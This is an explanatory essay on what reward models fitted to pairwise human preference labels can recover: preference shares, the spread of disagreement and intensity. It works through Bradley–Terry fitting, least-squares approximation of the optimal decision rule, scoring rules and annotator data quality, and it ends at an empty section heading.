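# Do reward models fitted to human preference labels recover the preferences behind them?

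## What would it mean for a reward model to recover human preferences?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers of AI language models fit reward models to human judgements, usually choices between two responses, and then use the scores to train a language model or to pick among its outputs. They rely on human judgements because some qualities, unlike the correctness of a sum, are hard to define with a formula. Nobody has written a program that checks whether a poem is good or an explanation is kind, but most people can read two poems and say which they like better.

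Whether a reward model recovers the preferences behind people's choices depends on which information about those preferences is wanted. A model can rank the more popular response first but badly misestimate how popular it is. Even a model that estimates popularity correctly can contain no information about who disagrees or how much they mind.

### How choices become scores

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called an annotator, chose. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, shows several interfaces for collecting preferences. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no middle, so annotators had to lean one way. Other scales have five points and let annotators call the two responses about equal. Some products collect only a thumbs up or down. Buyers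 of preference data also write pages of instructions about what should count as better. According to Lambert, almost everyone then discards the gradations and trains only on which response the annotator chose, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label.

Real datasets also typically contain only one comparison between any two responses, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In the PRISM dataset, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two annotators judge the same item. MultiPref is an exception. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how annotator pools differ, reports that each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons has four labels, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts.

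Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The preference share of response A over response B is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the assumption that this share is the logistic function of the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B):

share of A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

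If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the gap of 0.4 gives a share of about 60%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Only the gap counts, so scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would give the same prediction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that the data therefore fix the scores only up to a constant. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, one could add a different constant for every prompt without changing the predictions. If an answer to a medical question scores 3 and a limerick written for another prompt scores 2, it doesn't follow that the medical answer is better.

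Fitting means adjusting the function until its predicted shares match the labels as closely as possible. The match is usually measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. If the model predicts 60% for A, the loss is 0.51 when the annotator picks A and 0.92 when the annotator picks B. If sixty of a hundred annotators pick A, the average loss is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 50% and 0.984 for an overconfident 90%. The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true share, which is why a fit to yes-or-no choices can yield a percentage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

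The scores then go to work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe three stages. Developers train a language model to imitate good demonstrations, then fit a reward model to preference labels, then let the language model write responses and adjust it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. At this last stage researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. The adjustment aims to maximise

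average score − β × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets the price of moving. So the size of a score gap matters as well as its direction, because a large gap pays for a large move. Some methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy straight from the labels, with the Bradley–Terry assumption built into the formula.

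### Four targets

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour A and 40% favour B. The easiest thing to recover is the decision, meaning which of the two most people prefer. Any scores that put A above B get it right, whether the gap is 0.4 or 40. The optimal decision rule, also known as the Bayes rule, chooses the label that is more probable given the input. On this pair it always picks A and matches 60% of the labels, which is the highest accuracy possible. Picking A at random 60% of the time, in imitation of the annotators, would match only 52%. A reward model's accuracy of 60% can therefore be the best possible on pairs that divide people. The decision is the target when one asks whether a least-squares fit (the model with the smallest average squared difference between prediction and label) approximates the optimal rule, or whether a reward model can be more accurate than the people who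 labelled its data.

Recovering the preference share is harder, because the score gap has to be about 0.4, not just positive. Pukdee and colleagues argue that the share is the basic quantity comparison data encode, regardless of how the choices were produced. Two ideas help in judging whether a reward model has recovered it.

One standard is calibration, which requires that among the pairs where the model predicts 70% of annotators favour one response, that response wins 70% of the time. With one label on each of 1,000 such pairs, that means about 700 wins. A model can meet this standard and still be wrong on every pair. If the true share is 90% on half of those pairs and 50% on the other half, the total is still about 700. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter standard, pairwise calibration, for a collection of reward functions. On each pair, the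 fraction of functions that favour a response should match the fraction of annotators who favour it.

A reward model is misspecified when the true shares cannot take the form it assumes. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and predicts that 69% prefer A to C. If people actually split evenly between A and C, no three scores will reproduce all three shares, however many labels one collects. What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers is mainly a question about shares, as is how well predicted choice frequencies match actual ones. The number of labels needed depends on whether one wants to know the shares or only which option the majority prefers, since a majority is often clear long before its size is.

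Recovering preferences could also mean recovering how they are distributed across people. The 60/40 split in the earlier pair could arise because everyone is undecided and would choose A on six days out of ten, or because 60% of people would always choose A and 40% would always choose B. Always giving people A would disappoint everyone some of the time in the first case, and the same 40% every time in the second. Yet with one label per annotator, the two cases produce identical data. A third possibility, often forgotten, is that a fifth of people firmly prefer A and the rest have no preference but click at random because the form requires an answer.

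| Population | Labels for A | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers 60/40 | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% choose at random | 60% | 48% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Anonymous forced choices on a pair determine the preference share, but they only bound how much lasting disagreement there is and how many people have no preference. More labels of the same kind do not help. Asking the same annotators twice reveals the lasting disagreement, because the gap between the two disagreement columns is exactly half the paper's measure of it. Letting annotators abstain reveals how many people have no preference. These results are proofs, and the simulations were built to match them.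 The result about repeats assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first, so annotators who remember and repeat their first answer will look more settled than they are.

There is little data on how consistent real annotators are, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about their users, includes a small test. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. People who chose between the responses with 60/40 odds on every pair would have repeated their choice about 52% of the time, and people with fixed opinions 100%. These participants fall in between, but ten people are too few to say more. Questions about the distribution include what a single reward model learns from people who disagree, whether its scores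 show that they disagree, and whose preferences it tracks.

Intensity, or how much each person cares, is the hardest part to recover. Suppose the 60% who prefer A gain one unit of satisfaction from getting A instead of B, and the 40% who prefer B lose five. The average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so A wins the vote but makes people worse off on average. The labels don't record these gains and losses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method can learn the average reward across different types of people from anonymous choices.

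The problem arises even with one person. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally large. They prove that no training procedure restricted to such choices can always pick the model its developer would most prefer, because it cannot weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

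Bradley–Terry can be partly defended on the grounds that people waver more when they care less, so shares carry some information about the strength of a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants stuck to their choice in 34 of 46 cases where they had called a response much better, compared with 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better. But shares stop indicating strength as they approach 100%, as they do for the spelling error and the medical error.

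Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response, and they collected such answers on more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This is some evidence that choices miss intensity, though a model trained on amounts would be expected to predict amounts better. To make people comparable, they suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by the spread of that annotator's amounts, which in effect assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. I doubt that any purely statistical step could settle how strongly people care relative to one another. Whether a policy trained against an accurate reward reproduces people's preferences depends on both the share of people who prefer each response and how strongly they prefer it, since training trades gains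 on some prompts against losses on others.

### When is a label a random draw?

All of this leans on an idealisation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, spell it out: the share describes the whole population, and one annotator's label is "a random draw from the population". They remark that the field mostly relies on this without noticing. If it held, each label would be the toss of a coin whose bias is the preference share, and anyone with enough tosses could work out the bias. For that to be so:

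- the annotators must be a random sample of the people whose preferences matter;
- the labels must be independent, so that a few busy annotators do not stand in for a crowd;
- annotators must understand "better" in the same way, and answer from their own preferences and not from a guess at what the buyer wants;
- they must have a preference, and pay enough attention to report it;
- the wording, the order of the responses and the lack of a "neither" button must not push the answer one way;
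- nobody may discard labels because of how they came out.

Actual datasets don't meet the sampling conditions. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), 189 people recruited through Prolific produced all the labels in MultiPref, about 225 examples each. HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, drew on roughly 1,000 annotators, all in the United States. Both datasets required annotators to be fluent in English. Forty thousand labels from 189 people contain much less information about a population than the same number from forty thousand people, and collecting more labels from the same pool would not show what people outside it think.

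Inattention does limited damage. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who considers a pair properly with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. If annotators attend 80% of the time, a true share of 90% appears in the labels as 82%, and a true share of 60% appears as 58%. Because the shares shrink towards one half, a reward model fitted to them will underestimate the size of the majority, but it will still favour the response that the majority prefers.

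Errors that lean one way do not average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. One person in PRISM had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to believe that a preference lay behind those ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100 on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The reversed verdicts are not necessarily better, because an annotator who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. These are also ratings, not choices between two responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether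 filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. But if inconsistent annotators do tend to be more lenient, collecting more labels from the same pool will not remove the error, and the error can change which answer ranks highest.

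## When does a least-squares fit to noisy labels approximate the optimal decision rule?

Suppose that preference labels are random draws from the right population. If 60% of people prefer A, each label is still either a one, for an annotator who chose A, or a zero, for one who didn't. A least-squares fit to these labels nevertheless tends towards 0.6, the share who prefer A. The fit also gives a decision rule, which is to predict that most people prefer A if the fitted value is above one half. How well this works depends on the data, on which functions the model can represent, and on whether one wants the share or just the decision.

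### Splitting the squared error

Let x be an input and y its label, which is 0 or 1. Let η(x) be the true probability that y = 1 given x, and let g(x) be the model's prediction. For preference labels, x is a prompt with two responses, y is 1 if the annotator chose the first response, and η(x) is the preference share.

At any particular x the label is 1 with probability η and 0 with probability 1 − η, so the expected squared error is

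η(1 − g)² + (1 − η)g²

This multiplies out to η − 2ηg + g². Adding and subtracting η² gives

η(1 − η) + (g − η)²

The term η(1 − η) is the variance of the label, or label noise. It doesn't contain g, so no model can reduce it. The other term is the squared distance from the prediction to the true probability. If η is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. Predicting 0.6 would reduce it to 0.24, the minimum.

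Averaging over all the inputs gives

average squared error = average label noise + average of (g − η)²

The model with the smallest expected squared error on the labels therefore also has the smallest average squared distance to the true probabilities η, even though nobody has observed those probabilities. The best fit is η itself if the model can represent it exactly, and otherwise the closest function to η that the model can represent, with common inputs weighted more heavily than rare ones.

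The optimal decision rule chooses label 1 wherever η is above one half. Since η is unknown, the plug-in rule uses the least-squares fit g instead, choosing label 1 wherever g is above one half. This relies on η being the probability we care about, but η is the probability of the label that annotators actually record. If their mistakes favor one label, g approximates the mistaken probabilities.

### From the proof to trained models

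Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, trace the two-class case of this result to Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*. Textbooks often label the classes +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The least-squares fit then approximates η − (1 − η), the difference between the two class probabilities, and the decision depends on whether the fitted value is above zero. If the model is a weighted sum of fixed features, one matrix calculation gives the best weights.

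The algebra does not require a weighted sum, though. When neural networks became popular in the late 1980s, researchers derived the result again for them, and Richard and Lippmann cite seven such papers from 1989 to 1991. One of these, *The multilayer perceptron as an approximation to a Bayes optimal discriminant function* (Ruck, Rogers and colleagues, 1990), showed that the outputs of a multilayer perceptron, a network built from successive layers of simple units, approximate the class probabilities, whether there are two classes or many. In *Lecture 12*, a set of course notes on pattern recognition, Gutierrez-Osuna points out that the same holds for any adjustable function trained to minimise squared error on labels of this kind.

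According to Richard and Lippmann, engineers often mistakenly took an output well away from 0 and 1 as a sign that the network needed more training, or counted a decision as wrong unless the output for the correct class exceeded 0.5. But when classes overlap, an output of 0.6 may be exactly right, if 60% of such inputs belong to that class. Similarly, a reward model that gives one response a 60% chance of being preferred may be exactly right when people disagree about which response is better.

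Applying the proof to a trained model requires representative data, a rich enough class of functions, enough examples, and training that finds the minimum.

Selecting training examples by their labels changes η(x), whereas selecting them by their inputs, say by collecting more medical questions than poems, only changes where the model fits best. A model that can represent η exactly still learns η if examples are selected by input. Richard and Lippmann warn against a form of label-based selection that was common, which was to train on extra copies of the patterns a network often got wrong. The effect of selecting by label can sometimes be corrected. If the training data contain the classes in the wrong proportions, they advise dividing each output by the proportion of its class in the training data and multiplying by the correct proportion. Suppose half the patients in a training set are ill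 but only 1% of patients in the clinic are. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training set. In the clinic the odds fall to 9 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%.

In *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, Hornik (1991) proved that a network with a single hidden layer can, with enough hidden units, approximate essentially any target function as closely as desired. The theorem doesn't establish how many units a given problem needs or whether training will find the right weights.

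Richard and Lippmann made up two problems with a single numerical input and known probabilities, and trained three types of model on 4,000 examples per class. All three followed the true probabilities closely where examples were plentiful. Where examples were scarce, the multilayer perceptron did best, a network built from polynomials behaved erratically, and a network that adds up bell-shaped bumps fell to zero regardless of the true probability. These failures had little effect on the squared error, because it weights inputs by how often they occur. The same problem arises when a reward model scores responses unlike any that annotators compared. On the two-class problem, the estimates also got worse when Richard and Lippmann cut the data to 1,000 examples per class, or cut the perceptron from 24 hidden units to four. They also had to choose the size of each training update carefully, because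 the accuracy of the probabilities was fairly sensitive to it.

In *Least-Squares Learning and Approximation of Posterior Probabilities on Classification Problems*, Shoemaker, Carlin and colleagues (1991) measured the accuracy of networks' decisions separately from that of their probability estimates. They generated data from known distributions, so they could calculate the optimal rule's accuracy. On their easier problem, which had three heavily overlapping classes, this was 77.9%. Networks with two, three, four and five hidden units all came within 0.1 percentage points of it. But the two-unit networks' probability estimates had a typical (root-mean-square) error of more than 0.045, compared with 0.025 to 0.03 for the best of the larger networks. One two-unit network made the right decision more than 77.8% of the time, even though in one region it gave two different classes a probability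 above one half, which is impossible for true probabilities.

Their harder problem had six classes, based on measurements of radar emissions. They trained several kinds of classifier on 50 samples of 600 examples each. The optimal rule would have been right 96.3% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct decisions | Typical error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.1% | 0.180 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.2% | 0.099 |
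| Neural network | 95.5% | 0.052 |
| Kernel estimator | 95.9% | 0.039 |
| Quadratic | 95.9% | 0.037 |

The linear classifier's results show that too simple a class of functions increases error. The two classifiers at the bottom of the table had an advantage because Shoemaker and colleagues generated the data mostly from mixtures of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which suit both methods. The neural network also had an advantage, because they trained it five times on each sample and kept the best result. Error in the probabilities was only loosely connected to the rate of mistakes. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, had almost twice the network's error in the probabilities, but its rate of mistakes was only 1.3 percentage points higher.

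### Right decisions from wrong probabilities

Gutierrez-Osuna writes that network outputs approximate the true probabilities "if and only if" the network has enough hidden units, there are infinitely many examples and training does not get stuck in a local minimum. These conditions are about right for approximating the probabilities, but much weaker ones are enough for approximating the optimal decision rule.

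A wrong decision adds more error on some inputs than on others. At an input where η is 0.6, the optimal rule errs 40% of the time and the opposite decision errs 60%, so choosing wrongly adds 20 percentage points of error. In general, the added error is |2η − 1| wherever the model's decision differs from the optimal one, and zero everywhere else (Friedman, 1997, *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*).

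A guarantee follows in two steps. If the two decisions differ, then g and η lie on opposite sides of one half, so g must be at least as far from η as one half is. In symbols, |η − ½| ≤ |g − η|. Doubling both sides and averaging over the inputs gives

excess error ≤ 2 × average of |g − η|

The excess error is the amount by which the model's error rate exceeds that of the optimal rule. Because the average absolute error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, the excess is also at most twice the root-mean-square error. With two classes, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 in the probabilities lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A fit close enough to η therefore makes nearly optimal decisions.

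The actual increase in error is usually much smaller, because only a large prediction error can cause a decision mistake that adds much error. Near η = 0.5, a tiny prediction error can reverse the decision, but the reversal adds little error. At η = 0.9, a reversal adds 80 percentage points of error, but the prediction has to be off by at least 0.4 to cause one.

Friedman argues that a method can estimate probabilities more accurately and still make worse decisions. He treats the prediction at a given input as random, because it depends on the training sample, and approximates its distribution with a normal curve. Suppose the true probability is 0.8. One method's predictions average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its mean squared error is 0.04, and its prediction falls on the wrong side of one half in 6.7% of training samples. Another method's predictions average 0.58 with a standard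 deviation of 0.04. Its mean squared error is higher, at 0.05, because its predictions are usually too low by about 0.22, but they fall on the wrong side in only 2.3% of samples. Reducing the spread helps only if the average is on the correct side, and would make the decision wrong more often if the predictions averaged 0.48.

Friedman uses this to explain why crude classifiers with poor probability estimates are often about as accurate as sophisticated ones. It also makes accuracy weak evidence that a model's probability estimates are good. A reward model whose predicted shares all shrink towards 50%, as they do when annotators are inattentive, still picks the same responses.

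### A straight line through three points

When the model can't represent η, its closest approximation may fall on the wrong side of one half. An example shows that it can fall on either side. Let x take the values 0, 1 and 10, each equally often, with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95, and let the model be a straight line. With unlimited data, fitting the labels by least squares gives the same line as fitting the true probabilities. The average x is 11/3 and the average probability is 0.65. The sum of the products of the deviations from these averages is 3.25, and the sum of the squared deviations of x is 60.67, so the slope is 3.25/60.67, or about 0.054.

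| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Fitted line | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| True probability, with the last one changed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Fitted line | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

In the upper half of the table, the fitted line is off by 0.35 at x = 0 and by 0.39 at x = 1, but it gives the correct decision at all three points. In the lower half, the probability at x = 10 drops to 0.55. The correct decision there is still label 1, and the other two points are unchanged. But the lower value flattens the line, which reduces the prediction at x = 1 to 0.49 and makes the decision there wrong. The error rate is now 48%, compared with 22% for the optimal rule.

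A straight line can represent the optimal rule, which makes every decision correctly by choosing label 1 whenever x exceeds 0.5. A line with values of about 0.491, 0.501 and 0.593 would make the same decisions, and its average squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.1046. Least squares instead gives the line with the smallest distance, 0.1044, even though that line is 27 percentage points less accurate. More data would only bring the fit closer to the less accurate line.

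Developers can't rely on simple checks to catch such failures. Richard and Lippmann suggest comparing the average output with the actual frequency of the class, because a large difference indicates poor estimates. But a small difference is little evidence of good estimates, since both lines in the table, like any least-squares line that includes a constant term, pass this test perfectly.

For one well-known family of problems, a linear least-squares fit makes the optimal decisions even though its probabilities are wrong. In these problems, the two classes are equally common, and the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance (the same spread and orientation) but a different centre. The true probability of a class follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which a linear function can't match, but it crosses one half along a flat boundary (a straight line when there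 are two inputs). With enough data, the least-squares fit crosses one half at the same boundary. The fit has the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups.

If one class is more common, the fitted boundary has the correct direction but the wrong position. When a fraction p of the examples belong to one class, the optimal boundary moves from the midpoint by log(p/(1 − p)) in log-odds, while the least-squares boundary moves by (p − ½)/(p(1 − p)). For a 60/40 split these are 0.41 and 0.42, which is close enough. For 90/10 they are 2.2 and 4.4, so the fit favours the common class far too much. Preference data usually avoid this problem because presenting the two responses in random order makes "first" and "second" about equally common as answers.

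### Which losses recover the probability, and which only the decision?

Squared error and log loss both have their lowest expected value at the true probability. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. The decomposition shows that squared error is strictly proper, since predicting g instead of η adds (g − η)² to the expected loss. The expected log loss is −η log g − (1 − η) log(1 − g). Its slope is zero only where η/g equals (1 − η)/(1 − g), which means g = η, so log loss is also strictly proper.

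Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If 60% of labels are 1, the expected absolute error of a prediction g between 0 and 1 is 0.6(1 − g) + 0.4g, or 0.6 − 0.2g, which is lowest at g = 1. A model trained to minimize absolute error would therefore predict that everyone prefers A when only 60% of people do.

The same prediction minimizes both squared error and log loss, but the two penalize other predictions differently. Predicting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% gives the same squared distance as predicting 49.1% when it is 50%, but the excess log loss is nearly ninety times larger in the first case. Despite this difference, Richard and Lippmann found in their simulations that log loss gave no better estimates near 0 and 1 than squared error. When a model can get close to η everywhere, the choice between the two matters little.

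If only the decisions matter, a loss needs a weaker property than properness. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe call a loss classification-calibrated if, at every input where η isn't exactly one half, the best prediction on the wrong side of the threshold has a strictly higher expected loss than the best prediction overall. (This is unrelated to the calibration of predicted percentages.) They study losses that depend on the margin, which is the model's score multiplied by a label of +1 or −1, so a positive margin means a correct decision. A convex loss of this type is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, downward slope at a margin of zero. Squared error and the logistic loss both meet this condition.

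The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is used in support vector machines, a type of classifier. If η is the share of people who prefer a response, the score that minimizes the expected hinge loss is +1 whenever η is above one half, whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. Fitting with this loss therefore recovers which response most people prefer, but not how many prefer it.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe bound the excess error by a function of the excess loss for every classification-calibrated loss. Zhang had proved related bounds earlier in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (2004). For squared error on 0/1 labels, the excess error is at most 2√(excess loss), which is the root-mean-square version of the plug-in bound. For log loss, it is at most √(2 × excess loss). If training reduces the expected loss to the minimum, the error rate therefore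 falls to that of the optimal rule.

The minimum in these bounds is the lowest loss that any function could achieve, including functions that the model can't represent. If the best function the model can represent has a loss above that minimum, the excess loss never reaches zero, and the bounds allow a correspondingly large excess error however much data one collects. The bounds also don't imply that the function with the lowest loss in a restricted class makes the fewest mistakes in that class. The three-point example is a counterexample for both squared error and log loss. A logistic curve fitted to the changed probabilities gives 0.47, 0.49 and 0.59, the same as the straight line to two decimal places, and also gets x = 1 wrong. Searching directly for the line with the fewest mistakes would avoid the problem, but that search is generally too slow with many inputs and noisy labels, so people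 minimise a convenient loss instead.

A reward model built on a large language model can represent very complicated functions of a text, so it is much less restricted than a straight line. But the usual logistic fit to comparisons requires the share of labels favoring one text over another to depend only on the difference between the two texts' scores, and a bigger network doesn't relax that requirement.

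### Reward models fitted to ratings

Some developers avoid comparisons altogether. They ask annotators to rate single responses, say from 1 to 5, and fit a reward model to the ratings by least squares. The same algebra applies, with the average rating in place of the probability:

expected squared error = variance of the ratings + (g − average rating)²

A least-squares fit to ratings approximates the average rating that annotators would give a response. Unlike scores fitted to comparisons, predicted ratings for different prompts share a scale, though annotators may apply it differently to medicine and poetry.

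Choosing the response with the higher average rating is also a different decision rule from choosing the one most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people would rate A at 4 and B at 3, while the other 40% would rate A at 1 and B at 5. The majority prefers A, but B has the higher average, 3.8 to 2.8. Ratings contain some information about how much people care, which plain choices leave out. Using that information means accepting that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 1 to 2, and that each step is worth the same to everyone. An annotator who uses the whole scale will have more influence on the averages than one who gives everything a 3 or a 4.

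Nvidia's HelpSteer2 is the best-known dataset of this kind. Its annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and up to two more rated it if the others disagreed too much. HelpSteer2 then averages the three ratings closest to one another and rounds the result to a whole number. This reduces noise, but it also changes what the fit approximates. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 average 2.8, while the three that agree average 4. If two fifths of all annotators would give the response a 1, a model fitted to the averaged ratings will overestimate how much people like it.

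For a long time, public datasets contained either ratings or choices, for different responses, so nobody could tell which make for better reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang and colleagues collected choices on pairs of responses that already had HelpSteer2 ratings. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on each kind of label and tested the results on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The best model trained on ratings scored about the same as the best one trained on choices, whose training also used how strongly annotators preferred the response they chose. Training on ratings first and then on choices gave the highest score, 94.1%.

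The tie suggests that a developer who only wants to pick the better response can use whichever type of label is easier to collect. It provides little evidence about whether the scores themselves are accurate, because RewardBench counts a success whenever the better response gets the higher score. A model that rated every response a full point too low, or squeezed all its ratings between 3 and 3.5, would do just as well.

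## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model recover from comparisons?

A reward model fitted to choices between two responses has to find scores whose differences account for those choices, because it has no target value for each response, as a least-squares fit to ratings does. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the differences recover the preference shares, given enough labels. If the assumption fails, the fit is a compromise between the pairs that depends on how often annotators compared each pair.

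### Logistic regression on differences

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up weighted inputs and passing the total through the logistic function. A Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression with one input per response. The input is +1 for the first response in the pair, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Each response's weight is its score, r, so the total for a comparison of A with B is r(A) − r(B). In a reward model, a neural network computes the scores from the text, but the log loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

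The constant that the labels leave undetermined for each prompt does no harm in RLHF, because the policy chooses among responses to one prompt at a time. It matters to a developer who compares average scores across prompts to find where a language model does badly, because part of the difference between averages may come from those constants.

If each response has its own freely adjustable score, the best fit also matches each response's total number of wins. Raising r(A) slightly changes the total loss in proportion to A's predicted wins minus its actual wins, so the loss reaches its minimum only when the two are equal for every response. If A won 150 of its 200 comparisons, its predicted win probabilities over those comparisons add up to 150. The fit may still be wrong about how often A beats a particular response.

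### When can scores reproduce the shares?

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data and not from scores. For a given prompt, let P(A, B) be the frequency of records in which A beat B, and P(B, A) the frequency of records in which B beat A. The preference share of A over B is P(A, B) / (P(A, B) + P(B, A)). They prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the shares exactly if, and only if, each response has a positive number h such that

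P(A, B) / P(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair that annotators compared. The scores are then the logarithms of h.

The condition is easy to check with three responses. The product of h(A)/h(B), h(B)/h(C) and h(C)/h(A) is 1, so the odds must multiply to 1 around any loop, or equivalently, the log odds must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) both use this version. The condition is demanding. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 shares but only n − 1 free scores. For ten responses, nine scores would have to determine all 45 shares.

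If a prompt has only two responses, though, the comparisons can't form a loop, and some pair of scores always reproduces the share of comparisons each response won. A dataset with one pair per prompt therefore can't contradict the Bradley–Terry assumption on any single prompt. The assumption matters when the reward model ranks ten new responses to a prompt that nobody has compared.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a way to generate data that always meets the condition, which is to draw the winner and the loser independently. Suppose winners are A, B and C in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and losers in the proportions 20%, 30% and 50%. Then A beats B with frequency 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and B beats A with frequency 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A wins 71% of the comparisons between them. In general, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among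 losers.

Developers can produce data in which winners and losers are independent by having a strong language model write all the winners and a weak one write all the losers. The Bradley–Terry assumption then holds perfectly, but the scores measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, not human preference. When people choose, whether a response wins normally depends on the response it is compared with, so the winner and loser aren't independent. The rates at which people choose one response over another may still fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that if they do, some process with independent winners and losers would have produced the same rates.

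A Bradley–Terry model can fit comparisons perfectly even when its scores don't reflect considered judgement. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who pay limited attention and fall back on a default, such as favouring concise answers. If the default is consistent, Bradley–Terry scores can represent it exactly, and the fitted reward includes it. The default can reverse the order of two responses if it outweighs the difference that annotators notice between them.

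Uneven attention, however, almost always breaks the condition, even if the underlying preferences meet it. Suppose careful annotators would produce log odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three. If annotators skim when they compare A with C, and the log odds for that pair fall to 1, no set of scores can reproduce all three.

### What training minimises when the assumption fails

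The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved in RLHF, also measures how far a predicted share is from the true one. If the true share is p and the prediction is q, it is

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Adding and subtracting the loss of a perfect prediction splits the expected log loss in two:

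expected log loss = loss of a perfect prediction + KL

For a true share of 60%, the KL divergence is 0.311 if the model predicts 90%, but only 0.020 if it predicts 50%.

Pukdee and colleagues obtain the same result for the whole dataset by averaging over all the comparisons. The loss of a perfect prediction doesn't depend on the scores, so training minimises the average KL divergence from the true shares to the predicted ones, weighting each pair by how often annotators compare it. If the true shares fit the Bradley–Terry model, the minimum is zero and the fit recovers the true share for essentially every pair in the data. Otherwise, the fit converges to the closest shares that scores can produce, as measured by this weighted average.

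Log loss therefore splits up the same way squared error does, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. This is a case of a more general result. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), which extends the Bradley–Terry model to cyclic preferences, traces it to the statistician Halbert White's 1982 work on fitting models whose assumptions are false.

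### The annotator's implicit preference distribution

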